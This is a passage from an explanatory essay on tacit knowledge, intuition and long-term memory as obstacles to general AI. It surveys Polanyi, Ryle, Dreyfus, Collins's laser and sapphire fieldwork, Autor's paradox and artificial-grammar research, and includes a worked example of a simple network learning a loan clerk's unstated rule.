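# Tacit knowledge, intuition and long-term memory as obstacles to general AI

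## Tacit knowledge, intuition and memory, and what a language model has of each

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can act on but cannot fully put into words. Intuition is fast judgement without conscious reasoning, usually by recognising a familiar pattern. Long-term memory stores what a person has learned and can last for months, years or a lifetime. All three figure in the debate over what separates current AI from general AI, a system that could do the full range of human mental work, including work new to it. The debate is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and about the software that runs them.

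A bookkeeper in her third year at a firm that sells building supplies could write down much of what a replacement would need to know, such as the list of accounts, the tax return deadlines and the rule that two people sign any payment above a set sum. She would struggle to describe other things she does every week, such as how she words a reminder to a late-paying customer the firm needs to keep. When she scans a page of invoices, she stops at one and only afterwards works out that its amount is a round number, which this supplier's amounts never are. She also remembers the firm's history, including the warehouse move that left the stock figures wrong for a quarter. A handover document would convey the rules well but only part of the rest.

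### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The rules in that document are explicit knowledge, which people state in words, rules, formulas or diagrams that others can use. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, contrasted this with tacit knowledge. He began his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that any description of a person will usually fit millions of others, all of whom we could tell apart from that person at a glance. Economists now use the term Polanyi's paradox for the difficulty of automating work whose rules nobody can state.

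*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives a rule for balancing a bicycle. To correct a tilt of angle $a$ at speed $v$, the rider must steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/a$. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and memorizing it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the road (focal awareness) and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). Turning attention to these acts spoils the performance, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to keep playing. On this account, people cannot report the parts of a skill because they are using them to attend to something else.

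Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a regularity they cannot report. But the result is small compared with three years of bookkeeping, and Polanyi conceded that such studies had covered only a narrow part of the subject.

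Polanyi held that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil must close by his own effort, and what he discovers in doing so is what the teacher could not say. Medical students, for example, learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside. Polanyi allowed that observers can sometimes discover what the performer cannot say, as when motion studies identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He thought such studies would always be incomplete, because a learner must still find the knack of combining those acts. So calling knowledge "tacit" in his sense means that the skilled person cannot state it, and leaves open how much others could discover by watching. His broadest claim, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, was that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a driving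 manual is useless to a reader who cannot connect its words to a car.

Ryle drew a related distinction earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. He argued that no number of facts adds up to a skill. He imagined a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The poor player may memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others does not solve the problem, since he then has to know how to apply that one, and so on without end.

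Ryle and Polanyi made different claims that are easy to confuse. Ryle accepted that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he denied that having the explanation amounts to having the skill. Polanyi claimed that the skilled person usually cannot give the explanation. For the bookkeeper, Polanyi's claim means that her handover document will have gaps, and Ryle's means that even a complete document would not make her successor good at the job.

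Philosophers still dispute Ryle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* sets out the reply of the intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They argue that people act on facts without first contemplating them, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, so the regress need not start. They must still explain the case of a learner who watches a swimmer and is correctly told that she could swim that way too, but would still drown. Many intellectualists answer that she knows the fact but does not grasp it in a practical form. One version models the practical form on a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The argument about machines does not depend much on who is right, since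 both sides accept that hearing the fact did not teach her to swim.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who worked on both human psychology and AI, explained judgements like the bookkeeper's without assuming any special faculty. A cue in the situation gives the person access to information stored in memory from experience, and that information supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009) restate his definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. As when recognising a familiar face, the person is aware of the result but not of the process, which is why intuition and tacit knowledge overlap so much. Cycling involves tacit knowledge but not intuition, because the rider has a skill she cannot describe but is not making a judgement.

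Simon saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly looks ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where he also calculates. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, agreed with Simon that intuition is a defining feature of expertise, but they agreed on almost nothing else. According to Gobet, a psychologist of expertise, their theories differ on how much experts search and on whether intuition takes in a situation as a whole or part by part. Gobet finds empirical weaknesses in both theories. Simon's definition is more useful here because it describes something we can look for in a machine as well as in a person. It also shows how intuition fails, since a stored pattern helps only where new cases resemble old ones.

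### The kinds of human memory

Psychologists divide memory first by how long it lasts. *l-Lactate*, a review article on memory and behaviour, describes short-term memory as limited in capacity and lasting several seconds, and long-term memory as effectively unlimited in capacity. Working memory combines short-term storage of information with the mental work done on it, as when a person adds up a column of figures in her head. Its structure is unsettled, and *Working, declarative and procedural memory in specific language impairment* describes two models. In Baddeley's, a central executive directs information into separate stores for words and images. In Cowan's, working memory is a narrow focus of attention on the currently active part of long-term memory.

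For long-term memory, *Mathematical modeling of human memory* distinguishes three kinds:

- Episodic memory holds events that a person lived through, with their place and time. The bookkeeper's memory of the warehouse move is episodic.
- Semantic memory holds concepts and facts apart from the occasion on which she learned them, such as the rate of sales tax.
- Procedural memory holds skills that she acquired over many trials. It shows in action, and its contents are hard to put into words.

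Episodic and semantic memory together make up declarative memory, while procedural memory is non-declarative. *State-Dependent Memory* likens this division to Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. The classic evidence for the division comes from a patient known as HM. Surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy, and afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

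Jason Stanley and John Krakauer object, in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), that HM received spoken instructions each time and used them. *Knowledge How* reports a stronger version of the objection, that HM could not perform the task intentionally until someone reminded him what it was. His need for reminders suggests that practised skill and stated knowledge work together even in a case that textbooks use to show that they are separate. It does not explain his improvement, however, since the instructions did not get better from day to day.

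### Where a language model can hold information

A language model and its software have three places in which to keep what they use: weights, context window and harness.

The weights are the numbers inside the neural network. Training sets them by running the network on many examples and adjusting the numbers a little at a time so that its outputs improve. In normal use they stay fixed. Whatever the model has learned of grammar, accounting practice or a tactful tone is stored in the weights, in a form nobody can read like a manual. Developers can change the weights later through further training, called fine-tuning, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it had before.

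The context window is the text the model can read at once when it produces an answer. It holds the user's requests and documents, results from tools, and the model's own earlier output. This text lasts for the session at most, and for less if the session outgrows the window and the software has to cut or summarise it. Examples in the window can improve the model's performance without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, dates the broad demonstration of this in large language models to 2020.

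The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools and keeps its notes, memories and procedures. These stay outside the model and last until someone deletes or overwrites them. The model can use a stored note only after the harness fetches it and places it in the context window, a step called retrieval.

Suppose the building-supplies firm hands its books to such a system. The system posts a delivery charge to the wrong account, the owner corrects it, and it posts delivery charges properly for the rest of the session. When the session ends, the context window is cleared, and the weights have not changed. If the harness saved a note of the correction, the system can use it in the next session, provided that retrieval finds the note and the note is clear. Without a note, the system is likely to make the same mistake again. Even with a note, some information is lost. For example,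 the model may have had twenty invoices in its context that made a supplier's habits obvious, and a one-line rule will not restore that information.

The likeness to human memory is partial. The context window works roughly like working memory, though it holds text word for word and far more of it than a person can keep in mind. The weights hold what corresponds to semantic memory and much of procedural memory, and dated notes in the harness stand in for episodic memory. Stored procedures fit this comparison least well, because a written procedure is explicit knowledge. Ryle's point about the chess maxims therefore applies: the system needs know-how to use the procedure well, and that know-how has to come mainly from the weights. A model with fixed weights and a good harness keeps a record of its practice but benefits from the practice only as far as the record allows, which is almost the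 reverse of HM, who improved with practice he could not remember.

A model that words a tactful reminder without consulting any rules, or picks out an odd invoice without writing out its reasoning, behaves in a way that fits the definitions of both tacit knowledge and intuition. How far the resemblance goes is disputed.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* puts the general form in one line:

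$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights at step $n$, and $s_n$ is the stored state, which is whatever the learner retains outside the weights. The new experience $e_n$ can include records of what the system did, the results its tools returned, and any corrections or rewards. $U_n$ is the procedure that uses all three to produce the weights and stored state at step $n+1$. A system could fine-tune on the month's corrections, which would change $\theta$, file them as notes, which would change $s$, or do both.

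Most people who use a language model at work cannot change its weights. For a model with frozen weights the update becomes

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

and only the stored state moves. Follow this through three years of daily work, and the system ends with the weights it started with, $\theta_0$, and a much larger store, $s_N$. Everything the firm has taught it is in $s_N$. If someone wiped the store, the firm would have its first-day system back, which is not true of a bookkeeper who loses her notebook.

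*Continual Learning Exam* counts as stored state both notes and small auxiliary programs outside the main model, such as one that learns which past cases are worth fetching. Stored procedures can also change how the system learns next time, which is why $U$ has the subscript $n$. According to the paper, designers of current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex fix the routines for memory and skills in advance, and the agent (a model that acts through tools) chooses what to keep and reuse within those routines.

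The equation alone describes any kind of change, so a harness that saved only wrong conclusions would satisfy it. The paper therefore adds an aim to the definition: later performance should improve while useful earlier abilities survive. It also notes that having a store that persists between tasks does not show that an agent has become more capable.

General AI would need all three abilities because ordinary work draws on them together. A system without tacit knowledge could do only what somebody had managed to specify, and much of the bookkeeper's job is not specified anywhere. Without intuition, it would have to reason through every invoice because it could not quickly sense which few deserve the effort. A system that could not remember, however able, would know no more about the firm after a year than in its first week, and work new to it would stay new. People who accept all this still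 hold four different views about what stands in the way. One is that some know-how needs a body and a community. Another is that machines can learn know-how from examples, without anyone stating it. A third is that general AI must learn on the job through lasting changes to the system itself, and a fourth is that long context and written notes are enough without such changes.

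## The view that some know-how needs a body and a community

Hubert Dreyfus made the original case for this view in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers of the time wrote programs as rules that operated on stated facts, and many assumed that human skill also followed rules, which the person was unaware of. Dreyfus argued that a rule is useless until someone has judged what matters in the situation. Rules for making that judgment would require a further judgment, which is Ryle's regress applied to programs. He thought people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation, with bodies that move around in it and needs that make some of its features matter more than others.

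Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, later described how adults acquire a skill in five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speeds her instructor gives her. An advanced beginner also listens to the sound of the engine, which an instructor can point out but not define. A competent driver notices more cues than she can handle, so she picks a goal, such as saving time, and focuses on the cues relevant to it. A proficient driver senses that she is taking a wet bend too fast and then decides whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

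The Dreyfuses held that an expert driver has stopped following the novice's rules, rather than following them faster and without noticing, and that asking her to state them pushes her back towards driving like a beginner. They concluded that programs built by interviewing experts for their rules would never perform as well as the experts. Their theory of skill stages rests mostly on descriptions of drivers, pilots and chess players, with little experimental support, and is one of several theories in which Gobet finds empirical weaknesses.

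Half of the argument does not apply to neural networks that learn from examples, because they do not follow rules that anyone wrote and so avoid the regress. Dreyfus recognised this when he reissued the book in 1992. He still objected that a network has to learn which cases count as alike, and that it is unlikely to group them as people do unless it shares something of our bodies, our needs and our vulnerability to injury. If he is right, machines will go wrong in cases their examples did not cover. That claim is weaker than saying machines cannot have skills at all, and it is easier to test.

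### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, emphasizes the community more than the body. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to whether anyone could make it explicit. He counts building a working machine as one way of making knowledge explicit, so his classification is also largely about what machines could do.

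Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unstated because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Anyone who took the trouble could write it down bit by bit, and a machine could then have it.

Somatic knowledge is knowing how to do something with the body without being able to describe it, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that this too can be explained in principle. People cannot ride by Polanyi's steering formula because they would fall off before they finished the calculation, but that is an accident of how human bodies and brains work. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, a rider might have time to follow instructions. A machine with fast enough sensors and motors could follow them on Earth.

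Collective knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Cycling in traffic draws on it, because riders and drivers have to read one another's intentions, and the customs for giving way differ between places. One of Collins's examples is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A fighter could win a martial arts bout with a baseball bat, but the move would be wrong by the standards of the community of fighters. Collins says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that no series of small steps leads there from present science, though he allows that someone might explain the social realm tomorrow.

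Collins's conclusion was a stronger objection to machine intelligence when engineers had to explain a skill before they could build a machine to perform it. A neural network can learn a practice from examples even if its makers cannot explain it, and the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense. The conclusion holds now only if collective knowledge includes something that examples do not convey.

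### Lasers and sapphire

Collins's fieldwork is the best evidence that written accounts fall short. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five in North America through which the technique had reached Britain.

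Several people he spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff exchanges, and every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

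In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode. A builder who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. A builder who had visited a successful laboratory would copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, and could succeed without understanding inductance. Specifications could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

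Ordinary secrecy caused some of the gap. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article never contains enough for anyone else to repeat the work. Collins conceded that a new experimental technique was an unusually favourable case for his thesis.

A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), concerns measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A material's Q indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The study reports that a group at Moscow State University had for about twenty years claimed values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere got above about $5 \times 10^7$, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian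 figure. In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian physicist returned the next summer, and after another week's work he and the Glasgow group measured a Q above $10^8$. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), the working-paper version, describes what the Glasgow group learned from the Russian visitor. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any energy it loses to the thread or the clamp lowers the reading. The visitor used fine Chinese silk, where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short and sometimes greased it by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose, though only some of the Glasgow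 physicists had the right skin for this. The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They had been inclined to believe a figure that came up repeatedly in one morning, while the visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days.

Pinch (2013) questions the conclusions that Collins draws from some of his examples. He also sees a tension between Collins's realism about tacit knowledge and his constructivism about disputed experiments, where scientists cannot tell whether an experiment was done well until they agree on the right result. In the sapphire story, for example, the Western failures before 1999 could have meant that a skill was missing or that the Russian claim was mistaken. A missing skill became the obvious description only after the later success.

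Even as Collins describes them, these cases do not show that some knowledge is impossible to record. He says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, and that the abilities hardest to explain, like forming acceptable sentences, play no major part in the sapphire case. Somebody could have written "keep the lead short" or "use silk". The Russians had published a remark that a fatty film such as pork fat was important, and a diagram with a very short thread, though readers could easily take the diagram as schematic. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. Some of the skill was hard to put into words. For example, one experimenter judged whether there was enough grease by the look of the band it left on the crystal. But a judgement made by eye might be learnable from pictures, and researchers have recovered some know-how from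 records that experts left behind.

### How physicists decide what to read

The case that know-how needs a community is stronger when the skill is judging other people's work. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) starts from a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins once sent it to a small group of physicists in the field. One of them called it professionally done, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it.

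Collins and Thorne list eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the author, the journal or any similar article by him, and he had little record of achievement. The journal's authors tended to cite one another. The style was wrong in ways that are hard to specify, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper the physicists thought was out of date. Collins added his own reason, that physicists' training directs their attention to some journals and away from others. He and Thorne say that scientists acquire this kind of judgement mainly by talking in small groups with controlled membership. Language models have no access to these conversations, and almost nothing is written about a new idea while experts are deciding whether to take it seriously.

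Several of these reasons, however, rest on recorded facts. A system with a citation database could look up an author's publications and spot a journal whose contributors mostly cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text, but object that statistics of this kind would rule out all radical innovation. The physicists' criteria carry a similar risk, and one of them admitted that they might miss an unknown Einstein. But the physicists also have a sense of which odd claims deserve attention. When Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed that one type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues gave the idea some attention. Collins and Thorne say that wild ideas are considered in this way especially when their author has earned respect.

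Collins and Thorne also claim that the intelligence of language models lies in the people who wrote things down. They agree that models sometimes improve because of better design or training, but when a model suddenly solves a problem it used to fail, they think it is probably because people have published the answer or a developer has added it by hand. They tested this with a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of getting the car by switching. In April 2025, all 20 of the models they tried advised switching. They put the same question to people and kept ten of the fourteen replies, all of which raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat.

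This difference is striking, but it comes from one prompt, a handful of people and models that are now well out of date. A bigger problem is that the theory can explain either result. If a model fails, its failure can be put down to nobody having written about the problem, and if a later model succeeds, its success can be put down to somebody having done so since. Only new puzzles, tried on models before anyone publishes them, could test whether models need such writing to succeed. Collins and Thorne report one result that seems to count against the theory. After ChatGPT had learned to handle a published version of the puzzle with glass doors, Collins invented one in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so is a puzzle.

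*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder for Collins and Thorne to explain. In July 2026, someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra, which they had found with the AI model Fable. The model could not have learned the counterexample from the written literature, because it was not there. Collins and Thorne could answer that mathematics has fixed standards of proof, and they expect machines to contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the rules. Chuma and colleagues, who are promoting their own memory design, also report an observation by the mathematician Terence Tao that supports the importance of community. He notes that results now often come from people who prompted a model and cannot answer questions about what it found, and that fewer seminars, collaborations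 and newcomers follow. The model could find the counterexample without belonging to the community of mathematicians, but building on a result still usually depends on people who understand it.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a similar view to Collins and Thorne, describing large models as a technology that lets people use what other people have accumulated. This may well be right about where a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them, since a physicist also owes most of what she knows to others. Collins and Thorne expressly leave aside the possibility that people's growing understanding is nothing more than absorbing what their community says.

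### Machines that attend the meeting

Machines could in principle have access to the conversation. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of talk, and an employer could give a system all of these messages along with transcripts of meetings. They accept that a model could learn more of the tacit knowledge this way, but they have two reservations.

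One objection to training a model on recorded speech is that science controls who takes part in its conversations, and a model that learned from speech in general would have no such filter. This objection applies to recording everybody, but not to letting a system listen to one well-chosen group. Another objection is that learning from talk requires exposure in the right order. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field, yet he believes he still lacks part of what their judgements rest on, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. A model that joined the group would lack it too. It is disputed whether reading what physicists have written can replace years of training. Collins's career is also a problem for the argument that know-how needs a body, since he learned about the field by talking to physicists, not by doing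 their job.

A system that read every email at the building-supplies firm would see how the bookkeeper words her reminders and how customers reply. It would miss the reminders she decided against sending and what she and the owner agreed in the car park, though better recording would narrow these gaps. She also learned by taking part. When she misjudged the tone of a reminder in her first year, the owner told her so and a customer stopped replying, and she learned from her own mistake. A system that only observes has no such mistakes of its own to learn from. Letting it send reminders would remove some of this difference, because it could misjudge the tone and get the reply, provided that it can keep what it learns.

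A machine that learned a group's practices would still differ from a member in two ways. If it learned only from records, it would always be somewhat behind, because new unwritten practices keep appearing while old ones get written down. That delay might be trivial in bookkeeping but serious at the forefront of a science. The machine might also lack a member's standing. The Glasgow physicists kept trusting their Russian colleague through months of failed measurements because they had watched him work, and people may not trust a machine in that way. If they don't, it will miss some of what members tell one another, however well it learns.

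### Bodies and robots

The philosopher Barry Smith (2024) argues in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that AI models will never master practical knowledge. He borrows a list of tasks that Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, bet no machine would manage by the end of 2025. They include driving in an unfamiliar place without human help, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, babysitting in a strange house and looking after an infirm person. Smith adds others, such as resolving a dispute and managing a company.

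Smith's argument is mathematical. All these tasks involve complex systems, such as organisms, families and conversations, whose behaviour has no regular statistical distribution. Nobody can therefore collect data that represent how such a system will behave, and an AI model cannot work without such data because it uses them to predict outputs. But Smith lists producing and interpreting language among the few things AI can already do, even though he counts every conversation as a complex system. People also manage families and conversations without representative data, so he needs a further reason why a machine could not.

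Driving is the task on which robots have come closest. By 2025 Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. Streets full of people should count as a complex system if a family does, and the cars coped with them. They did not meet Marcus's condition, because they kept to areas the company had mapped in advance and could get advice from remote staff. The taxis are therefore evidence against Smith's claim of impossibility, but they don't show how well a machine would do in a place nobody had prepared.

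A robot that learned to ride forest trails would count against Smith and against the bodily half of Dreyfus's argument, at least if its body were nothing like ours. It would not count against Collins, who already thinks a machine could balance. Caring for an infirm man is a harder test because it mixes the kinds of knowledge that Collins separates. Lifting him out of bed is a bodily skill, but knowing when he would rather struggle up by himself depends on what he and the people around him consider dignified. A robot could be able to lift him well and still misjudge when to help.

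## The view that know-how can be learned from examples

Children learn to speak grammatically from adults who could not state the grammar. People who hold this view think machines can learn skills in a similar way. They accept Polanyi's point that we know more than we can tell, but they see it as an obstacle to programming, which requires a description of the skill. A system that learns needs examples of people using the skill instead.

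### Autor and Polanyi's paradox

David Autor, an economist at MIT, named the obstacle in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). To write conventional software, a programmer has to understand every step of the task. Autor thought this explained much of what computers had and had not taken over. They ran payrolls and sorted lists, and he thought they were taking over bookkeeping jobs because the core tasks follow precise procedures. But nobody could write a program to break an egg over the edge of a bowl, identify a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph.

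Autor described two ways round the paradox. One, which he called environmental control, is to simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needs flexibility. In warehouses that used the Kiva system, robots carried whole racks of shelves across a level floor to human workers, who still handled the goods. The detailed maps behind Google's driverless car, the forerunner of Waymo's taxis, were another example. The building-supplies firm could similarly require every supplier to send invoices in one electronic format. Environmental control reduces the need for know-how, but only where someone can control the surroundings.

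The other way is machine learning, which Autor explained with the problem of recognising a chair. An engineer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back or no legs. A definition loose enough to include them also includes tables. Any schoolchild can recognise chairs more reliably without being able to say how. A machine learning system starts from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, and works out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely. Autor noted the irony that a trained program cannot explain its decisions to its programmers either.

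Autor had several doubts about the method. The tools of the time were erratic. IBM's Watson, for example, beat human champions at *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities in the same match. Some computer scientists suspected that learning systems would only be right on average and would miss many of the most important exceptions. He also wondered whether pictures could teach a machine what a chair is for. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and we rule it out by thinking about what it would be like to sit on.

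Trained networks now routinely identify birds from photographs and write persuasive paragraphs, so the method Autor doubted has worked for at least two of his examples. The worry about exceptions is harder to dismiss, because a system can get most of them wrong and still have a high average score.

### How a network acquires a rule that nobody has stated

Suppose a clerk at a small lender sorts loan applications. She passes most and sets some aside for a closer look, but when asked why, she can only say that those files feel wrong. A programmer cannot write code from that answer, but he can collect her past decisions. For each file he also records three facts, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the stated income is a round number ($x_1$), whether the applicant's account is new ($x_2$) and whether the loan is large for the income ($x_3$).

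A very simple network multiplies each fact by a weight and adds a constant:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

It sets the file aside if the score $s$ is above zero. The three weights and the constant all start at zero. After each file, the program compares the network's answer with the clerk's. The error $e$ is 1 if she set the file aside and the network passed it, −1 if the network set aside a file she passed, and 0 if they agree. The program then makes a correction:

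$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + e\,x_i, \qquad b \leftarrow b + e$$

File A has a round income and a new account, and the clerk set it aside. The network scores it 0 and passes it, so the correction raises $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ to 1. File B has only a round income, and the clerk passed it. The network now scores it 2 and sets it aside, so the correction returns $w_1$ and $b$ to 0. With these weights the network gets files C and D right, and it makes no mistakes when the program goes through the four files again.

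It has learned the wrong rule, however. Only $w_2$ is above zero, so the network sets aside every new account and ignores everything else. Files E and F expose the mistake:

| File | Round income | New account | Large loan | Clerk's decision | Score after training on A–D | Score after training on A–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | set aside | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass | 0 | −1 |
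| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | set aside | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | pass | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | set aside | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | pass | 1 | 0 |

If the program continues with all six files, the numbers settle after five more passes at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$, $w_3 = 2$ and $b = -2$. The network now sorts every file as the clerk did. It would also set aside a file with all three features, which scores 3, and pass a file with none, which scores −2, although neither was among the six examples. The clerk had been setting aside any file with at least two of the three features. Neither she nor the programmer knew this, and the rule is not written anywhere in the program.

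Large networks learn in broadly the same way, but they have billions of weights in many layers, and their errors are measured by degree instead of as right or wrong. A language model trains mostly by predicting the next word of a text. If the text is a tactful reminder to a late payer, the error is larger when the model predicts a blunter word, so training adjusts the weights to make tactful wording more likely, without anyone defining tact.

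The loan example is easier than real work because the programmer chose three facts that turned out to matter, and knowing what to look at is often a large part of a skill. Networks with many layers can find useful features in raw text or images on their own, but they usually need far more examples.

### Learning a grammar without being taught it

The psychologist Arthur Reber set people a similar problem in 1967. He wanted a laboratory version of language learning, according to Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues in *Implicit Learning*. He produced strings of letters from a finite-state grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street. Any route from the entrance to the exit spells a grammatical string. In the standard form of the experiment, people memorise some of these strings without knowing that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them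 that rules exist and asks them to sort new strings, half of which are grammatical.

People typically get 60 to 70 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. They usually cannot describe the rules, and often say they were guessing. Researchers concluded from this that people had worked out the rules unconsciously, according to *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge* (Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau, 1992).

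The main challenge came from Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), who proposed in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* that people simply learn which pairs of letters go together. Someone who has often seen TX and never XT can reject a string containing XT without knowing anything else about the grammar. In one experiment, people were very poor at judging ungrammatical strings made of permitted pairs in the wrong places, though still better than chance. In another, people's conscious recognition of the pairs appeared sufficient to explain their scores on the standard test. Reber and another psychologist, Mathews, defended the older interpretation, that people abstract the rules. Perruchet and Pacteau replied in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge about Artificial Grammar* that neither had given a compelling reason to believe it.

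*The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning* notes that the way experimenters choose the materials may make grammatical strings look more grammatical. If so, 50 per cent is the wrong baseline, and the scores partly reflect the choice of materials rather than learning.

There is better evidence that this kind of learning differs from deliberate memorising. In *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia*, patients did significantly worse than healthy people on tests of episodic and working memory, but were about as good at telling grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. This resembles HM's improvement at mirror drawing. The result does not show whether the patients had learned rules or pairs.

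If Perruchet and Pacteau are right, the experiments are weak evidence for unconscious knowledge of rules, because people could recognise the pairs they relied on. The experiments are still good evidence that people can learn to sort new cases from examples alone. The participants were much like the network after four files, when it gave the right answers by following a simpler rule than the clerk's. Permitted pairs in the wrong places revealed the difference, as files E and F did for the network.

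### Davies's conditions and Budding's reply

Correct answers alone do not show what a system has learned. The philosopher Martin Davies addressed this problem in 1990 with an account of tacit knowledge based on a system's internal workings. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can meet a slightly relaxed version of its requirements.

For Davies, tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program that looks up a stored rule has explicit knowledge of the rule. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match it, and the same answers may match other rules equally well. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody has written the rule into it, but something inside it does the rule's work. Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a small network that reads a sentence about a landmark and answers "Paris"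 or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
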